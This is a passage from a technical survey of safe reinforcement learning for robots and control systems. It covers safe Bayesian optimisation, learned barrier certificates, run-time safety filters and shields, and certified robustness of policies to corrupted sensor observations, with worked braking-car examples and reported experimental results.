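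Wabersich and Zeilinger (2017), in *Scalable synthesis of safety certificates from data with application to learning-based control*, avoid a grid by looking only for ellipsoidal safe sets, which they find with convex optimisation. A small example of theirs shows why it helps to learn the error state by state. A state x must stay between −2 and 2 and follows

dx/dt = x + d(x) + u

where the control u can't exceed 2 in size and the unknown term is d(x) = −x³. If the designer knows only that d is never larger than 8 in size, no safe set exists, because d might push outwards with a force that u can't match. But measurements at the two ends show that d pushes inwards there, so the whole interval is safe even with u = 0.

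*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019) computes error bands for whole planned trajectories and requires each plan to end in a set from which safe actions still exist.

### Testing controller settings instead of states

Engineers often only want to tune a few settings of an existing controller. SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, does this without a model of the dynamics. Let f(a) be the performance of the robot with setting a, and call the setting safe if f(a) is at least some threshold h. SafeOpt also needs a Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how much f can change per unit of distance between settings. Fiedler and colleagues describe the steps of each round:

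1. Fit a Gaussian process to the tests so far, and compute a lower and an upper bound on f for every setting.
2. Extend the safe set. A new setting a′ joins it if some safe setting a has a lower bound of at least h + L × (distance from a to a′).
3. Within the safe set, mark the settings that could still be the best and those whose test might extend the set.
4. Test the marked setting with the widest band.

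Suppose h = 0, L = 3 and the setting is a feedback gain. If the lower bound at a gain of 2.0 is 0.6, every gain from 1.8 to 2.2 is safe. If a test at 2.2 then gives a lower bound of 0.9, the safe set extends to 2.5.

SafeOpt finds the best setting it can reach in this way, so if an unsafe gap separates two safe ranges of gains, it stays in the range where it started. The guarantee also applies to complete runs of one task. Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that policies tuned like this are specific to the task, and that someone has to reset the system between runs.

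### A barrier trained with five models

Neural networks can take the place of both the Gaussian process and the grid. Luo and Ma (2022), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, train a policy, a barrier function and a model of the dynamics together, and aim for zero violations during training. Their algorithm, CRABS, gives the barrier function the form

h(s) = 1 − ln(1 + exp(f(s) − f(s₀))) − b(s)

where f is a neural network, s₀ is the starting state, and b is a hand-written function that is close to 0 in typical safe states and above 1 in unsafe ones. Whatever f computes, h is about 0.31 at the start and negative in every unsafe state. Training only has to ensure that the policy never leads from a state with h ≥ 0 to one with h < 0.

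CRABS trains five networks to predict the state that follows an action, using the same data but different random initial weights. Their predictions tend to agree where data are plentiful and differ elsewhere, and CRABS requires h ≥ 0 at all five predicted states. It keeps 10,000 candidate states, moves them towards the worst violations it can find, and adjusts the barrier and the policy there.

During exploration, CRABS draws 100 noisy versions of the policy's action and uses one that passes the barrier test. If none passes, it uses the policy's original action. As the five models improve, the region with h ≥ 0 can grow, and an extra term in the training loss penalizes any shrinkage.

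Luo and Ma tested CRABS on four simulated pendulum and cart-pole tasks, each with two to four state variables. In three of them, high reward requires going close to the safety limit, for example by swinging a pole as far as possible without letting it pass about 86 degrees. Over four runs per task, CRABS had no violations during training and earned reasonable rewards. SAC, CPO, Recovery RL and SQRL all had many violations, with at least 80 unsafe runs even on the simple pendulum. SAC earned more than CRABS on two tasks. A version of CRABS with a fixed, hand-designed barrier also had many violations, so learning the barrier seems to matter.

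Luo and Ma say they don't offer an end-to-end formal guarantee. The barrier argument would be a proof if the predicted set of next states always contained the true one and if no violating state existed. But five point predictions will almost never include the exact next state, and a random search can miss a violation. CRABS therefore relies on the true state being close enough to the predictions for h to stay positive there too. This worked in small simulations, but Luo and Ma report that learning a sufficiently accurate model gets harder as the number of state variables grows.

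The starting policy also weakens the claim of zero violations. Luo and Ma obtained it by training ordinary SAC for 100,000 steps and picking the first safe policy among regular checkpoints. Any violations in that earlier run don't appear to be included in the total, though they would count on a real robot.

### What the designer has to know beforehand

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that nobody can certify a policy as safe without some assumption about the structure of the unknown dynamics. If grip could change arbitrarily between two neighbouring points on a road, for example, tests at both points could not rule out an icy patch between them.

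A safe starting policy is probably the easiest requirement to meet. A car can begin by driving slowly, and a nominal model is often accurate enough near the target to design a cautious controller. The confidence band is harder to justify. Fiedler and colleagues found that every implementation they knew of for SafeOpt and its variants replaced the theoretical β with a heuristic, often a constant of 2, 3 or 4. In 2025, *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* still described a fixed β as the norm.

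Fiedler and colleagues tested how much this matters by generating 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and 10,000 noisy data sets for each. With β = 2, the band failed to contain the whole function for 27% of the data sets on average, though the rate differed greatly between functions. They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on a single function and counted the runs that included an unsafe test.

| Choice of β | Runs with an unsafe test |
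|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| Formula with the true norm | 0 |
| Formula with a norm of 2.5, which is too low | 1,338 |

With δ = 0.01, at most about 100 such runs would have been acceptable. An engineer can't fix this by tuning β on the real machine either, because each mistake would cause an accident.

The formula restores the guarantee only if B is correct, and Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, know of no way to derive B from the knowledge engineers usually have. The many mathematical expressions for the norm either need exact values of the function or give only lower bounds. Choosing a huge B as a precaution makes the band so wide that the safe set may never grow, and it's hard to judge what counts as huge. The kernel can also be wrong. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*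 (2026) mentions safety violations caused by wrongly chosen kernel parameters.

### Replacing or estimating the norm

Fiedler and colleagues propose to take the norm out of the safety argument. Their algorithm, LoSBO, assumes only a Lipschitz constant L and a limit E on the size of the noise. After a test at setting a with result y, a new setting a′ is safe if

y − E − L × (distance from a to a′) ≥ h

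With y = 0.9, E = 0.1, L = 3 and h = 0, every setting within about 0.27 of the tested one is safe. If the assumptions hold, this guarantee is certain. The Gaussian process is used only to choose where to test next, so an inaccurate confidence band can slow the search but can't make it unsafe. However, LoSBO lacks SafeOpt's proof that the search will reach the best reachable setting, although it explored well in experiments on synthetic functions.

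Fiedler and colleagues argue that engineers can derive L from physics or detailed simulations. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, reply that L is about as hard to estimate as the norm. In their example, a system follows x′ = ax and its reward depends on its distance from zero. Starting from 1, the state after 100,000 steps is almost zero if a = 0.9999 but about 22,000 if a = 1.0001. The reward can therefore change most steeply at the edge of the safe settings, where L matters most. Estimating L from tests doesn't solve this, because the tests must already be safe and may miss the steepest slope. Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest doubling the largest slope in the data. This adds a margin but doesn't guarantee that the slope stays below that value in untested states.

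Tokmak and colleagues estimate the norm from data instead. In each round, they generate 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements so far, rank them by norm, and use roughly the 80th highest norm as B. A separate neural network can raise this value but not lower it. With their settings, the theorem gives 99% confidence that all tests are safe with probability at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%.

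The theorem assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same probability distribution as the norms of the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is itself a form of prior knowledge. In a check on 200 artificial functions, the estimate of B was too low for only two, but those functions were also random combinations of kernel bumps, so the check is weak evidence about real machines.

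The results on control tasks are more informative. Tokmak and colleagues trained SAC policies on six simulated tasks, changed the simulators, for example by adding wind, and then tuned a constant correction to each policy's actions. Their method improved the reward on all six tasks without violating the limit, while SafeOpt with a low guess for the norm often violated it. On a real rotating pendulum, they tuned two controller gains over 30 rounds, and every test was safe.

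Recent work also derives error bands under different noise assumptions. *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise* (Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues, 2026) derives a tight band that holds with certainty when the noise has a known maximum size. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) compares several bands in a safe-control task, where the older band that gives the formula for β had the lowest success rate. A narrower valid band allows more actions but still requires knowing the norm. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) makes the computation practical for larger data sets, but it still requires an upper bound on the norm of the model error, as does *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

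## Safety filters and shields at run time

A Lyapunov or barrier proof for a trained network covers only that network, so engineers have to repeat it whenever further training changes the policy. A safety filter moves the proof to a separate component between the policy and the machine, so the policy itself can be far too large for any verifier. At every step the policy proposes an action, and the filter uses a model to check where that action could lead, then passes it on, adjusts it or replaces it.

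### How a filter makes an uncertified policy safe

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, base the safety guarantee on a test of each action. An action passes only if every state it could lead to is permitted and offers at least one further action that passes. If the system starts in a state with such an action, the filter can always find another at the next step, so the system never leaves the permitted states. The test may reject some safe actions but must never accept an unsafe one.

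Brunke and colleagues write the filter as a small optimisation problem that it solves at every step:

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to f(x, u, w) ∈ Ω for every possible disturbance w

Here Ω is a safe set, and the filter executes the solution u. The policy appears only in the objective, not in the constraint, so the guarantee holds for any policy, even an untrained or random one. The guarantee meets Level III if the set of possible disturbances contains every disturbance that can occur. When the designer knows neither a bound on the disturbances nor their distribution, the constraint has to cover an ambiguity set.

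A filter can meet the safety guarantee and still be useless, for example by keeping a car parked. Krasowski and colleagues warn that an overcautious test leaves the policy with only trivial actions.

### Shields from a finite model and a logical rule

If the system has finitely many states, a computer can work out the safe set exactly. Suppose a car's distance to the wall and its speed are whole numbers. At each step the policy changes the speed by −1, 0 or 1, and the car then moves toward the wall by its new speed. It crashes if the distance drops below 0. From distance 0 and speed 2, even braking causes a crash, so the computer marks this state as unsafe. From distance 2 and speed 3, braking leads to the state just marked and the other actions cause a crash, so the computer marks this state too. It continues until it finds no more states to mark. A filter built from this calculation is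 called a shield. From distance 4 and speed 3, only braking leads to an unmarked state, so the shield blocks the other two actions.

Temporal logic extends this to rules about sequences of events. It adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic, so an engineer can write "after a red light, stay out of the junction until the light is green". Software turns the rule into an automaton, a small state machine that records whether the last light was red. The same calculation then runs on pairs of a car state and an automaton state.

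Manganaris and colleagues give the example of an office robot that must never be in the conference room while it is occupied and must eventually visit the break room. A shield can enforce the first rule by blocking actions. It can't enforce the second this way, because no single action violates a requirement to visit a room eventually. How strict the shield must be about the conference room depends on the model. If a meeting can start while the robot is inside, the shield has to keep the robot out at all times. If the model guarantees that meetings start only in an empty room, the robot may enter when the room is unoccupied.

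Alshiekh and colleagues introduced a shield of this kind for reinforcement learning in 2018. According to Krasowski and colleagues, the policy outputs a ranked list of actions and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one, or a random safe action if none on the list is safe. Preparing the shield takes time exponential in the number of states, which restricts the method to small finite models.

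### Barrier filters and the braking car

A control barrier function handles continuous states without listing them. Suppose a car is travelling at 12 m/s when a wall comes into view 20 m ahead, and the designer assumes that the brakes can always deliver a = 4 m/s². As before, the barrier is the distance left over after a full stop:

h = d − v²/(2a) = 20 − 144/8 = 2 m

When the car brakes at u, h changes at the rate v(u/a − 1), so the barrier condition dh/dt ≥ −h becomes

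12(u/4 − 1) ≥ −2, or u ≥ 3.33 m/s²

If the policy proposes 3.5 m/s², the filter passes it on. If the policy proposes 1 m/s², the filter raises it to 3.33.

Now suppose the true limit is 3 m/s². The car needs 24 m to stop and has only 20 m, so it hits the wall at about 4.9 m/s even if it brakes as hard as it can from the start. The filter still calculates an initial margin of 2 m because its formula uses the assumed 4 m/s².

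Detecting the wall earlier doesn't fully solve the problem. With a policy that never brakes, the filter first intervenes 30 m from the wall, where h is 12 m. It brakes gently at first and harder as h shrinks, but by the time it commands more than 3 m/s², the car can no longer stop in time and hits the wall at about 2.4 m/s. A filter designed for braking at 3 m/s² would start at 36 m and prevent the crash, but it would brake earlier than necessary on good roads.

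When there are several motors and the action enters the dynamics linearly, finding the nearest permitted action becomes a quadratic program, which standard software solves quickly. Moving obstacles make a valid h even harder to find.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi methods calculate the largest possible safe set instead of relying on a barrier that someone has guessed or trained. They assign each state the value

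V(x) = max over controls, min over disturbances, of the smallest safety margin at any future time

A state is safe if V is at least zero. If the margin is the braking car's distance to the wall, V is the smallest distance the car reaches when it brakes as hard as it can. With brakes that always deliver 4 m/s², V is 20 − 18 = 2 m. If a disturbance can weaken them to 3 m/s², V falls to 20 − 24 = −4 m.

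The filter doesn't change the policy's actions while V is positive, and switches to the safest possible action when V reaches zero. A policy that drives at 12 m/s and never brakes can therefore continue until it is 18 m from the wall, where the filter applies the full braking of 4 m/s². The barrier filter starts braking 12 m earlier, but much more gently. Brunke and colleagues mention work that combines the two methods for smoother control.

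Krasowski and colleagues consider the usual method of computing V on a grid infeasible beyond about four state variables, but Brunke and colleagues report an extension that handled a quadrotor model with ten state variables.

### Predictive filters with a backup plan

A predictive filter plans ahead at each step, so it does not need to calculate the whole safe set in advance. It searches for a sequence of actions that respects all limits and ends in a terminal set, a small region where a simple controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. The first action should be as close as possible to the one the policy proposes. The filter executes only that action and then plans again. If the next search fails, the filter carries out the rest of the previous plan, which still leads to the terminal set. To allow for disturbances, the plan tracks a set of possible states instead of a single path.

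For the braking car, the terminal set can be all states in which the car is stopped short of the wall. If the policy proposes not braking for 0.1 s, the car will be 18.8 m from the wall and need 18 m to stop, so the filter allows the action. One step later, the same action would leave only 17.6 m, with 18 m still needed. The filter instead brakes at about 1.3 m/s², the least that still lets the car stop in time. After that, the car must brake fully until it stops.

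Stopping from 12 m/s takes 3 s, or 30 steps. A filter that plans only 20 steps ahead can stop the car only from 8 m/s or less, so at 12 m/s it would find no safe plan even though one exists. A larger terminal set would allow a shorter plan, but the designer must first prove that it is safe.

Brunke and colleagues tested a predictive filter on a simulated cart that balances a pole. They deliberately used a poor PPO policy, which broke the limits on its own but stayed within them when filtered. The filter changed the actions most when the system was about to leave the permitted states or the states from which the filter could still correct it. Brunke and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept and give no count of violations over repeated runs.

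### Replacing, projecting or masking an action

If the barrier filter permits decelerations from 3.33 to 4 m/s² and the policy proposes 1, a permitted action can be obtained in several ways. Replacement substitutes a safe action chosen without regard to the proposal, either a random one from the permitted range or a fixed emergency action such as 4. Projection picks the nearest permitted action, 3.33. Masking lets the policy choose only from the permitted range. Krasowski and colleagues do this for continuous actions by rescaling the full range onto the permitted one, so 1 on a scale from 0 to 4 would become 3.5. Their version requires both ranges to have the same centre, which these do not.

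They compared these methods on an inverted pendulum and on a quadrotor with six state variables that moves in a vertical plane. They used five algorithms with ten random seeds each, and gave every method the same safe set. All the filtered policies stayed safe. The table gives average quadrotor rewards over 30 episodes after training, where values closer to zero are better. Replacement uses random safe actions. The percentages are the share of steps at which the filter changed the action.

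| Algorithm | No filter | Replacement | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.86 | −0.39 (23%) | −0.31 (47%) |
| PPO, discrete actions | −0.11 | −0.13 (2%) | −0.34 (46%) |
| TD3 | −0.90 | −0.19 (12%) | −0.25 (26%) |
| SAC | −0.88 | −0.15 (5%) | −0.20 (52%) |

Without a filter, continuous PPO, TD3 and SAC had violation rates of 94% to 96%, so the filter improved both safety and reward. Unfiltered discrete PPO had no violations in these episodes, and projection considerably reduced its reward. Masking gave the best filtered result for TD3, at −0.16, and the worst for continuous PPO, at −0.43.

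Krasowski and colleagues recommend replacement, which did best on average and was the easiest to implement for continuous actions. Projection tends to put the system at the edge of the safe set, where few safe actions remain at the next step. Small numerical errors can then leave the optimisation without a solution, so projection also needs an emergency action. Krasowski and colleagues caution that results from two stabilisation tasks are not enough to determine which method is best in general.

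### Conflicts between policy and filter

A policy trained without a filter may keep proposing actions that the filter rejects. The machine then repeatedly approaches a limit and the filter pushes it back, a jerky behaviour that control engineers call chattering. Training with the filter on lets the policy learn the effects of its proposed actions after filtering.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a good enough safety filter does not lower the best long-run return a safe policy can achieve. The paper calls a filter perfect if it changes an action only when that action could take the system out of the largest possible safe set. A policy that never risks leaving this set proposes only actions that a perfect filter passes, so it earns the same return with or without the filter. Any policy combined with the filter also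 never fails, so the best return with the filter equals the best return of any safe policy without it. An algorithm that converges on ordinary decision problems also converges with the filter, because the filter acts as part of the environment.

In tests on Safety Gymnasium, Oh and colleagues observed no violations during training, and the final policies performed at least as well as unfiltered ones. But the theorem requires a perfect filter, and the barrier filter for the braking car isn't perfect. At 12 m/s and 25 m from the wall, it requires braking at 1.67 m/s², although the car could safely coast for another 7 m.

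The theorem doesn't ensure that the policy is safe without its filter. An unsafe proposal receives the same reward as the action that replaces it, so training doesn't discourage it. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured the consequences on a simulated Crazyflie, a small quadrotor. The drone had to follow a figure of eight that extended slightly beyond its position limits, so perfect tracking would have violated them. The researchers trained PPO with and without a predictive filter, and in the filtered runs they subtracted from the reward a penalty proportional to the squared size of each correction. The highest possible return was 250.

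| Training | Return with filter | Return after removing filter | Training steps with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |

With a small penalty, the policy depended on the filter so heavily that it was almost useless without it. A penalty weight of 10 removed this dependence on average, but every policy still violated the constraints once the filter was off. Training with the filter also reduced chattering. At a weight of 1, a measure of how abruptly the inputs changed fell from 16.4 to 7.5. The gain in return was less impressive, because a policy trained without the filter but with a penalty for violations reached a return of 210.3 when it flew with the filter. Each training step took about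 five times as long with the filter.

The penalty also helped in the quadrotor comparison by Krasowski and colleagues, where it raised the average reward of discrete PPO with projection from −0.34 to −0.24 and cut the share of changed actions from 46% to 2%. PPO should learn from the action it proposed, because it assumes that its data come from its own policy. When continuous PPO learned from the filter's random replacements instead, it ended up needing the filter on 86% of steps.

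*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) tries to train a safety filter's behaviour into the policy so that drones can fly without the filter. In 18 real flights, no propeller came within 3 cm of an obstacle's rim. But in one narrow layout, two drones touched in the central opening because the policy had sent them to converging positions. A filter that checked those positions might have prevented the contact.

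### Safe sets for robots with many joints

The version of the Unitree G1 humanoid robot used in recent experiments has 29 joints. The joint angles and speeds alone make 58 state variables, far too many to compute the safety value on a grid. Researchers therefore either train a network to approximate the safety value or use a much simpler model of the robot.

*FAITH* (2026) takes the first route and trains PPO through a learned filter, using a reward that covers only the task. When the network finds no safe action, the filter picks the action with the lowest predicted peak harm. On a real G1, the filter ran 50 times a second and kept the robot out of a region marked by boxes. The paper notes that learning errors rule out a formal guarantee and that the hardware demonstrations include no safety statistics. *λ-Reachability* (2026) also learns safety values for the G1. To prepare an avoidance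 policy for the real robot, it starts from a walking policy, adds reward terms for a ball, and trains with random friction, varying body mass and periodic pushes.

A simpler model makes the calculation exact again, but only for the model. Filters for four-legged robots often treat the robot as a unicycle, a point with a heading and a forward speed. Krasowski and colleagues accept such simplifications if a disturbance term covers every difference from the real machine. Engineers can check this against recorded motion. But a unicycle model doesn't represent where the feet land, so *Shield-Loco* (2026) runs a physics simulator inside a predictive filter to stop a four-legged Unitree Go2 from stepping on objects such as phones and cables. The filter predicts five footsteps ahead and replans three times a second, while the walking policy acts 50 times a second, so the policy can take about 17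 actions before the filter accounts for a sudden change.

Barrier functions are harder to use with cameras because they need distances and speeds, not pixels. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) trains a network in simulation to imitate, from colour images alone, a barrier filter that has access to the true state. On a wheeled robot, the network took 9.2 ms per decision. Over 180 real episodes, it raised the rates of success and of collision-free runs for several navigation policies. The network can make mistakes that the original filter would not. Each combination of policy, filter setting and environment was tested in only ten episodes, so even a combination with no collisions could have a true collision rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence.

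### Late and inaccurate measurements

Brunke and colleagues note that most of these methods assume direct access to the state, and they list estimation errors and time delays among the open problems. For the braking car, measurement errors and a delay can together use up the margin even if neither would do so alone. Suppose the distance could be wrong by 0.5 m and the speed by 0.3 m/s. In the worst case, the wall is 19.5 m away and the car is moving at 12.3 m/s, so the margin drops from 2 m to 0.59 m. If the brakes also respond 0.1 s late, the car travels another 1.23 m before braking and the margin becomes −0.64 m.

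A filter can allow for measurement error and delay by taking the worst state consistent with the measurements and predicting it forward to when the command takes effect. Some predictive filters include bounds on measurement error in this way. The guarantee then holds only if the sensors' errors stay within those bounds, so Krasowski and colleagues argue that engineers must verify the perception system too. This is difficult on a robot like the G1. In *FAITH*, the laser scanner delivers ten scans a second, so the filter may act on a scan that is 0.1 s old. In that time, a person walking at 1.5 m/s moves 15 cm. The experiments did not measure the effect of such delays or of sensor noise.

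### When the model is wrong

Every safety filter relies on a model instead of trusting the policy to be safe. *LEAP-CBF* (2026) shows how this can fail on hardware. A Go2 robot had to walk through four waypoints while avoiding a small drone. In the training model, the drone kept a constant heading and speed, but in the test it randomly turned towards the robot. During one such turn, the robot collided with the drone when using a Hamilton-Jacobi filter but avoided it when using the LEAP filter. The collision doesn't contradict Hamilton-Jacobi theory, since the model didn't include the drone's turn. LEAP also had the highest overall safety rate.

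Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues made a similar compromise in their quadrotor experiments. The largest difference between predicted and measured states on the real drone was 0.127, but they treated the biggest errors as outliers and designed the filter for errors up to 0.052. They also softened the constraints so that the optimisation would always have a solution. These choices are sensible engineering, but the filter loses the theory's hard guarantee as a result. In five real flights per policy, filtered training raised the average return from 263.5 to as much as 316.1, compared with 311.7 for unfiltered training with a penalty.

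One remedy is to monitor the model while the system runs. Fulton and Platzer combined action masking with a check on whether recent transitions fit the model, and later allowed several candidate models, at least one of which must be correct. Monitoring may not be enough for the braking car, because braking at 2 m/s² looks the same whether the car's limit is 3 or 4 m/s². The difference appears only when the filter commands more than 3 m/s², and by then the car may be too close to the wall to stop. Detecting the difference in time would require braking hard while the wall is still far away.

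## Certified bounds under corrupted observations

The braking filter could allow for measurement errors because a simple formula gives the car's stopping distance. A neural policy has no such formula, and a small error in its observations can change its action completely. Certificates can still bound the damage from such errors, even when an adversary chooses the errors.

### An adversary between the sensor and the policy

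*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) models the setting as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. When the true state is s, the adversary shows the policy another state ν(s) from a permitted set B(s). The policy chooses its action based on ν(s), but the next state depends on that action and the true state s, under the usual dynamics. In a robust Markov decision process, by contrast, the adversary changes the dynamics. B(s) is usually the ball of observations within a distance ε of s. The distance is often the largest change to any single number in the observation (the ℓ∞ norm), but certificates based on Gaussian noise usually use the square root of the sum of the squared changes (the ℓ2 norm).

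Small errors can add up over an episode. Suppose a car's policy steers only by compass, keeping the observed heading parallel to the road, and an adversary shifts every reading by 1 degree. At 12 m/s, the car drifts sideways by about 2 cm in each 0.1 s step, which hardly matters. After 10 seconds it is 2.1 m off course and has left its lane.

A single well-timed error can also cause a crash. Suppose the car approaches the wall at 12 m/s, a speed at which it needs 12 m to stop, and the policy brakes fully once the observed distance is below 13 m. At 12.8 m the policy should brake, and the car would stop with 0.8 m to spare. If the adversary adds 0.3 m to that one reading, the observed distance is 13.1 m and the policy coasts for another step. The car is then 11.6 m from the wall and can't stop in time.

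*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) notes that there may be no optimal policy among those that use a fixed rule to map the current observation to an action, so the best defence may need more than such a rule. Its method alternates between training the policy and training an adversary, which can make the policy more robust but doesn't certify it.

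### CARRL: choosing the best guaranteed value

Lütjens, Everett and How introduced CARRL in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). CARRL is added to a trained deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the value of each available action. If the adversary can move the observation by at most ε, the true state must lie within ε of the corrupted observation. CARRL uses bound propagation to find a lower bound on each action's value over all states within that distance, then takes the action with the highest lower bound.

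Suppose that at the observed distance the network assigns a value of 10 to coasting and 8 to braking, so an ordinary DQN coasts. If the lower bounds over the ball are 2 for coasting and 7 for braking, CARRL brakes instead.

On a task that rewards balancing a pole for up to 200 steps, uniform noise with σ = 0.25 in the observations cut the DQN's reward from 199 to 141. CARRL with ε = 0.05 raised it to 180. This is a good experimental result, but the certificate doesn't explain it, because most of the noise was larger than 0.05. CARRL also caused fewer collisions in a collision-avoidance task.

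Kumar, Levine and Feizi point out in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that CARRL's guarantee applies to the network's estimate of the value, not to the reward the policy will actually earn. If the DQN was trained without an adversary, its estimate also assumes that all later observations are correct. A continuing attack violates that assumption, so the bounds for single steps don't add up to a bound for the episode. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a later paper on CARRL, leaves continuous actions and disturbances in the dynamics to future work.

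### Policy smoothing: bounding the whole episode

Kumar and colleagues bound the outcome of the episode directly. Their method, policy smoothing, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in every observation before the policy sees it. The adversary has a budget B for the whole episode, so the ℓ2 norm of all its changes together may not exceed B. If the smoothed policy succeeds with probability at least p when nobody attacks, then under any such attack

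probability of success ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. "Success" can be any yes-or-no property of the episode, such as a total reward above some threshold.

The formula comes from the worst-case task, in which the episode succeeds exactly when the first noisy reading stays below a threshold. Without an attack, this happens with probability p, so the threshold lies Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above the true reading. An adversary that raises the reading by B moves it B/σ standard deviations closer to the threshold.

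The hard part of the proof is that a real adversary can choose each change after seeing how the policy responded to earlier noisy observations, so the attacked observations no longer follow a simple shifted Gaussian. Kumar and colleagues prove that this freedom doesn't lower the bound. The worst case is still an adversary that uses its whole budget on one number in the first observation.

For example, let p = 0.95, σ = 0.2 and B = 0.2. Since Φ⁻¹(0.95) is 1.645, the guarantee is Φ(1.645 − 1), or about 0.74. The table shows how quickly the guarantee falls as the budget grows. Its second column gives the change per step if the adversary spreads its budget evenly over 100 steps.

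| Total budget B | Change per step | Guaranteed success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.74 |
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

In practice, p is estimated from rollouts. If 9,500 of 10,000 noisy rollouts succeed, a 95% lower confidence bound on p is about 0.946, and the guarantee for B = 0.2 drops slightly to 0.73.

To bound an average reward, Kumar and colleagues apply the formula to many reward thresholds and add up the results. Suppose a policy earns 1 point for each step it survives, up to 100 steps. Without an attack, 95% of noisy episodes last all 100 steps and the rest end at step 50, so the average is 97.5. Under an attack with B = σ, the policy still earns the first 50 points and has at least a 74% chance of earning the other 50, which guarantees an average of at least 87.

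### CROP: certifying single actions

A different kind of certificate shows that the policy's action in a given state won't change. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, provide certificates for both actions and total reward. For actions, they average the Q-network's output over many noisy copies of the observation and take the action with the highest average. If q₁ and q₂ are the averages for the best and second-best actions, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, no change smaller than

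r = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂))

can alter the choice. With σ = 0.2, q₁ = 0.7 and q₂ = 0.5, this certified radius is 0.052.

More noise doesn't always give a larger radius. Doubling σ to 0.4 would double r if the two averages stayed the same, but averaging over a wider region tends to bring them closer together. If they became 0.58 and 0.52, r would fall to 0.030.

If the environment is deterministic and the adversary's change at each step is smaller than every radius along the trajectory, the whole episode and its reward stay the same. This argument fails if the radius is too small at a single state, even when a different action there would do no harm. Wu and colleagues therefore add a tree search, which also requires a deterministic environment. Wherever the attack exceeds the radius, the search lists every action the adversary could cause, follows each resulting path to its end, and reports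 the lowest total reward. The search can become very large, since 20 steps with two possible actions each produce over a million paths.

For random environments, Wu and colleagues smooth whole trajectories, much as policy smoothing does. Their adversary may change every observation by up to ε, so its total budget over H steps is ε√H. One of the resulting bounds uses only the range of possible rewards and how fast the smoothed average can change. In the 100-step example, with ε = 0.02 and σ = 0.2, it guarantees an average of about 18 points, compared with 87 from policy smoothing.

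Wu and colleagues' second bound is on percentiles of the reward, and they found it much tighter than the first. With the same numbers, the median reward under attack is at least the 16th percentile of the reward without an attack. That percentile is 100 points in the example, because only 5% of unattacked episodes end early. But the median can be 100 even if almost half of the attacked episodes fail early.

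### What the experiments certified

Kumar and colleagues tested policy smoothing on pole balancing, Mountain Car and two Atari games, Freeway and a version of Pong that ends after one goal. They computed each certificate from 10,000 episodes at 95% confidence. On pole balancing and one-goal Pong, the smoothed policy's guaranteed reward under any attack within the budget was higher than the reward an unprotected policy earned under an actual attack. Under attack, the smoothed policies earned much more than the certificates guaranteed. The bound may be loose for these tasks, or the attack may have been weak, and Kumar and colleagues say they can't tell which.

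The method failed on a full game of Pong, which lasts until one player has 21 goals. The bound allows for tasks in which one early change affects all later rewards, but each round of Pong depends only slightly on the one before. The budget needed for a real attack also grows with the number of rounds. An adversary that uses a budget of 0.2 in each of 21 rounds needs a total budget of 0.2 × √21 ≈ 0.92. With σ = 0.2, an outcome with probability 0.95 would then have a guaranteed probability of only 0.002.

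Wu and colleagues used CROP to compare nine training methods on Pong, Freeway, pole balancing and a highway driving simulator. On Freeway, policies could tolerate noise up to σ = 1, and RadialRL, which trains against a bound on the worst-case loss, had the largest certified radii. More smoothing barely helped policies produced by ordinary training, training with noisy observations or adversarial training. Over a wide range of attack sizes, the certified reward from the tree search equalled the reward under an actual attack, so the bound was tight.

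Pong was much harder to certify. Noise between 0.01 and 0.03 suited almost all the methods, and the tree search guaranteed a non-zero reward only when both the noise and the attack were small. The certified radius also rose and fell periodically as the ball moved, so a policy can be much easier to mislead at some moments than at others. Methods that did equally well under attack sometimes had very different certificates.

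### Guarantees for risk-averse objectives

*Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) bounds the average reward by optimisation instead of going through separate thresholds. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extend this approach to the exponential utility

(1/β) ln E[exp(βR)]

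where R is the return and β is negative. Low returns count for more than in the average, as they do in CVaR, but without a sharp cut-off. In the 100-step example, the average without an attack is 97.5, while the utility with β = −0.1 is 78.8.

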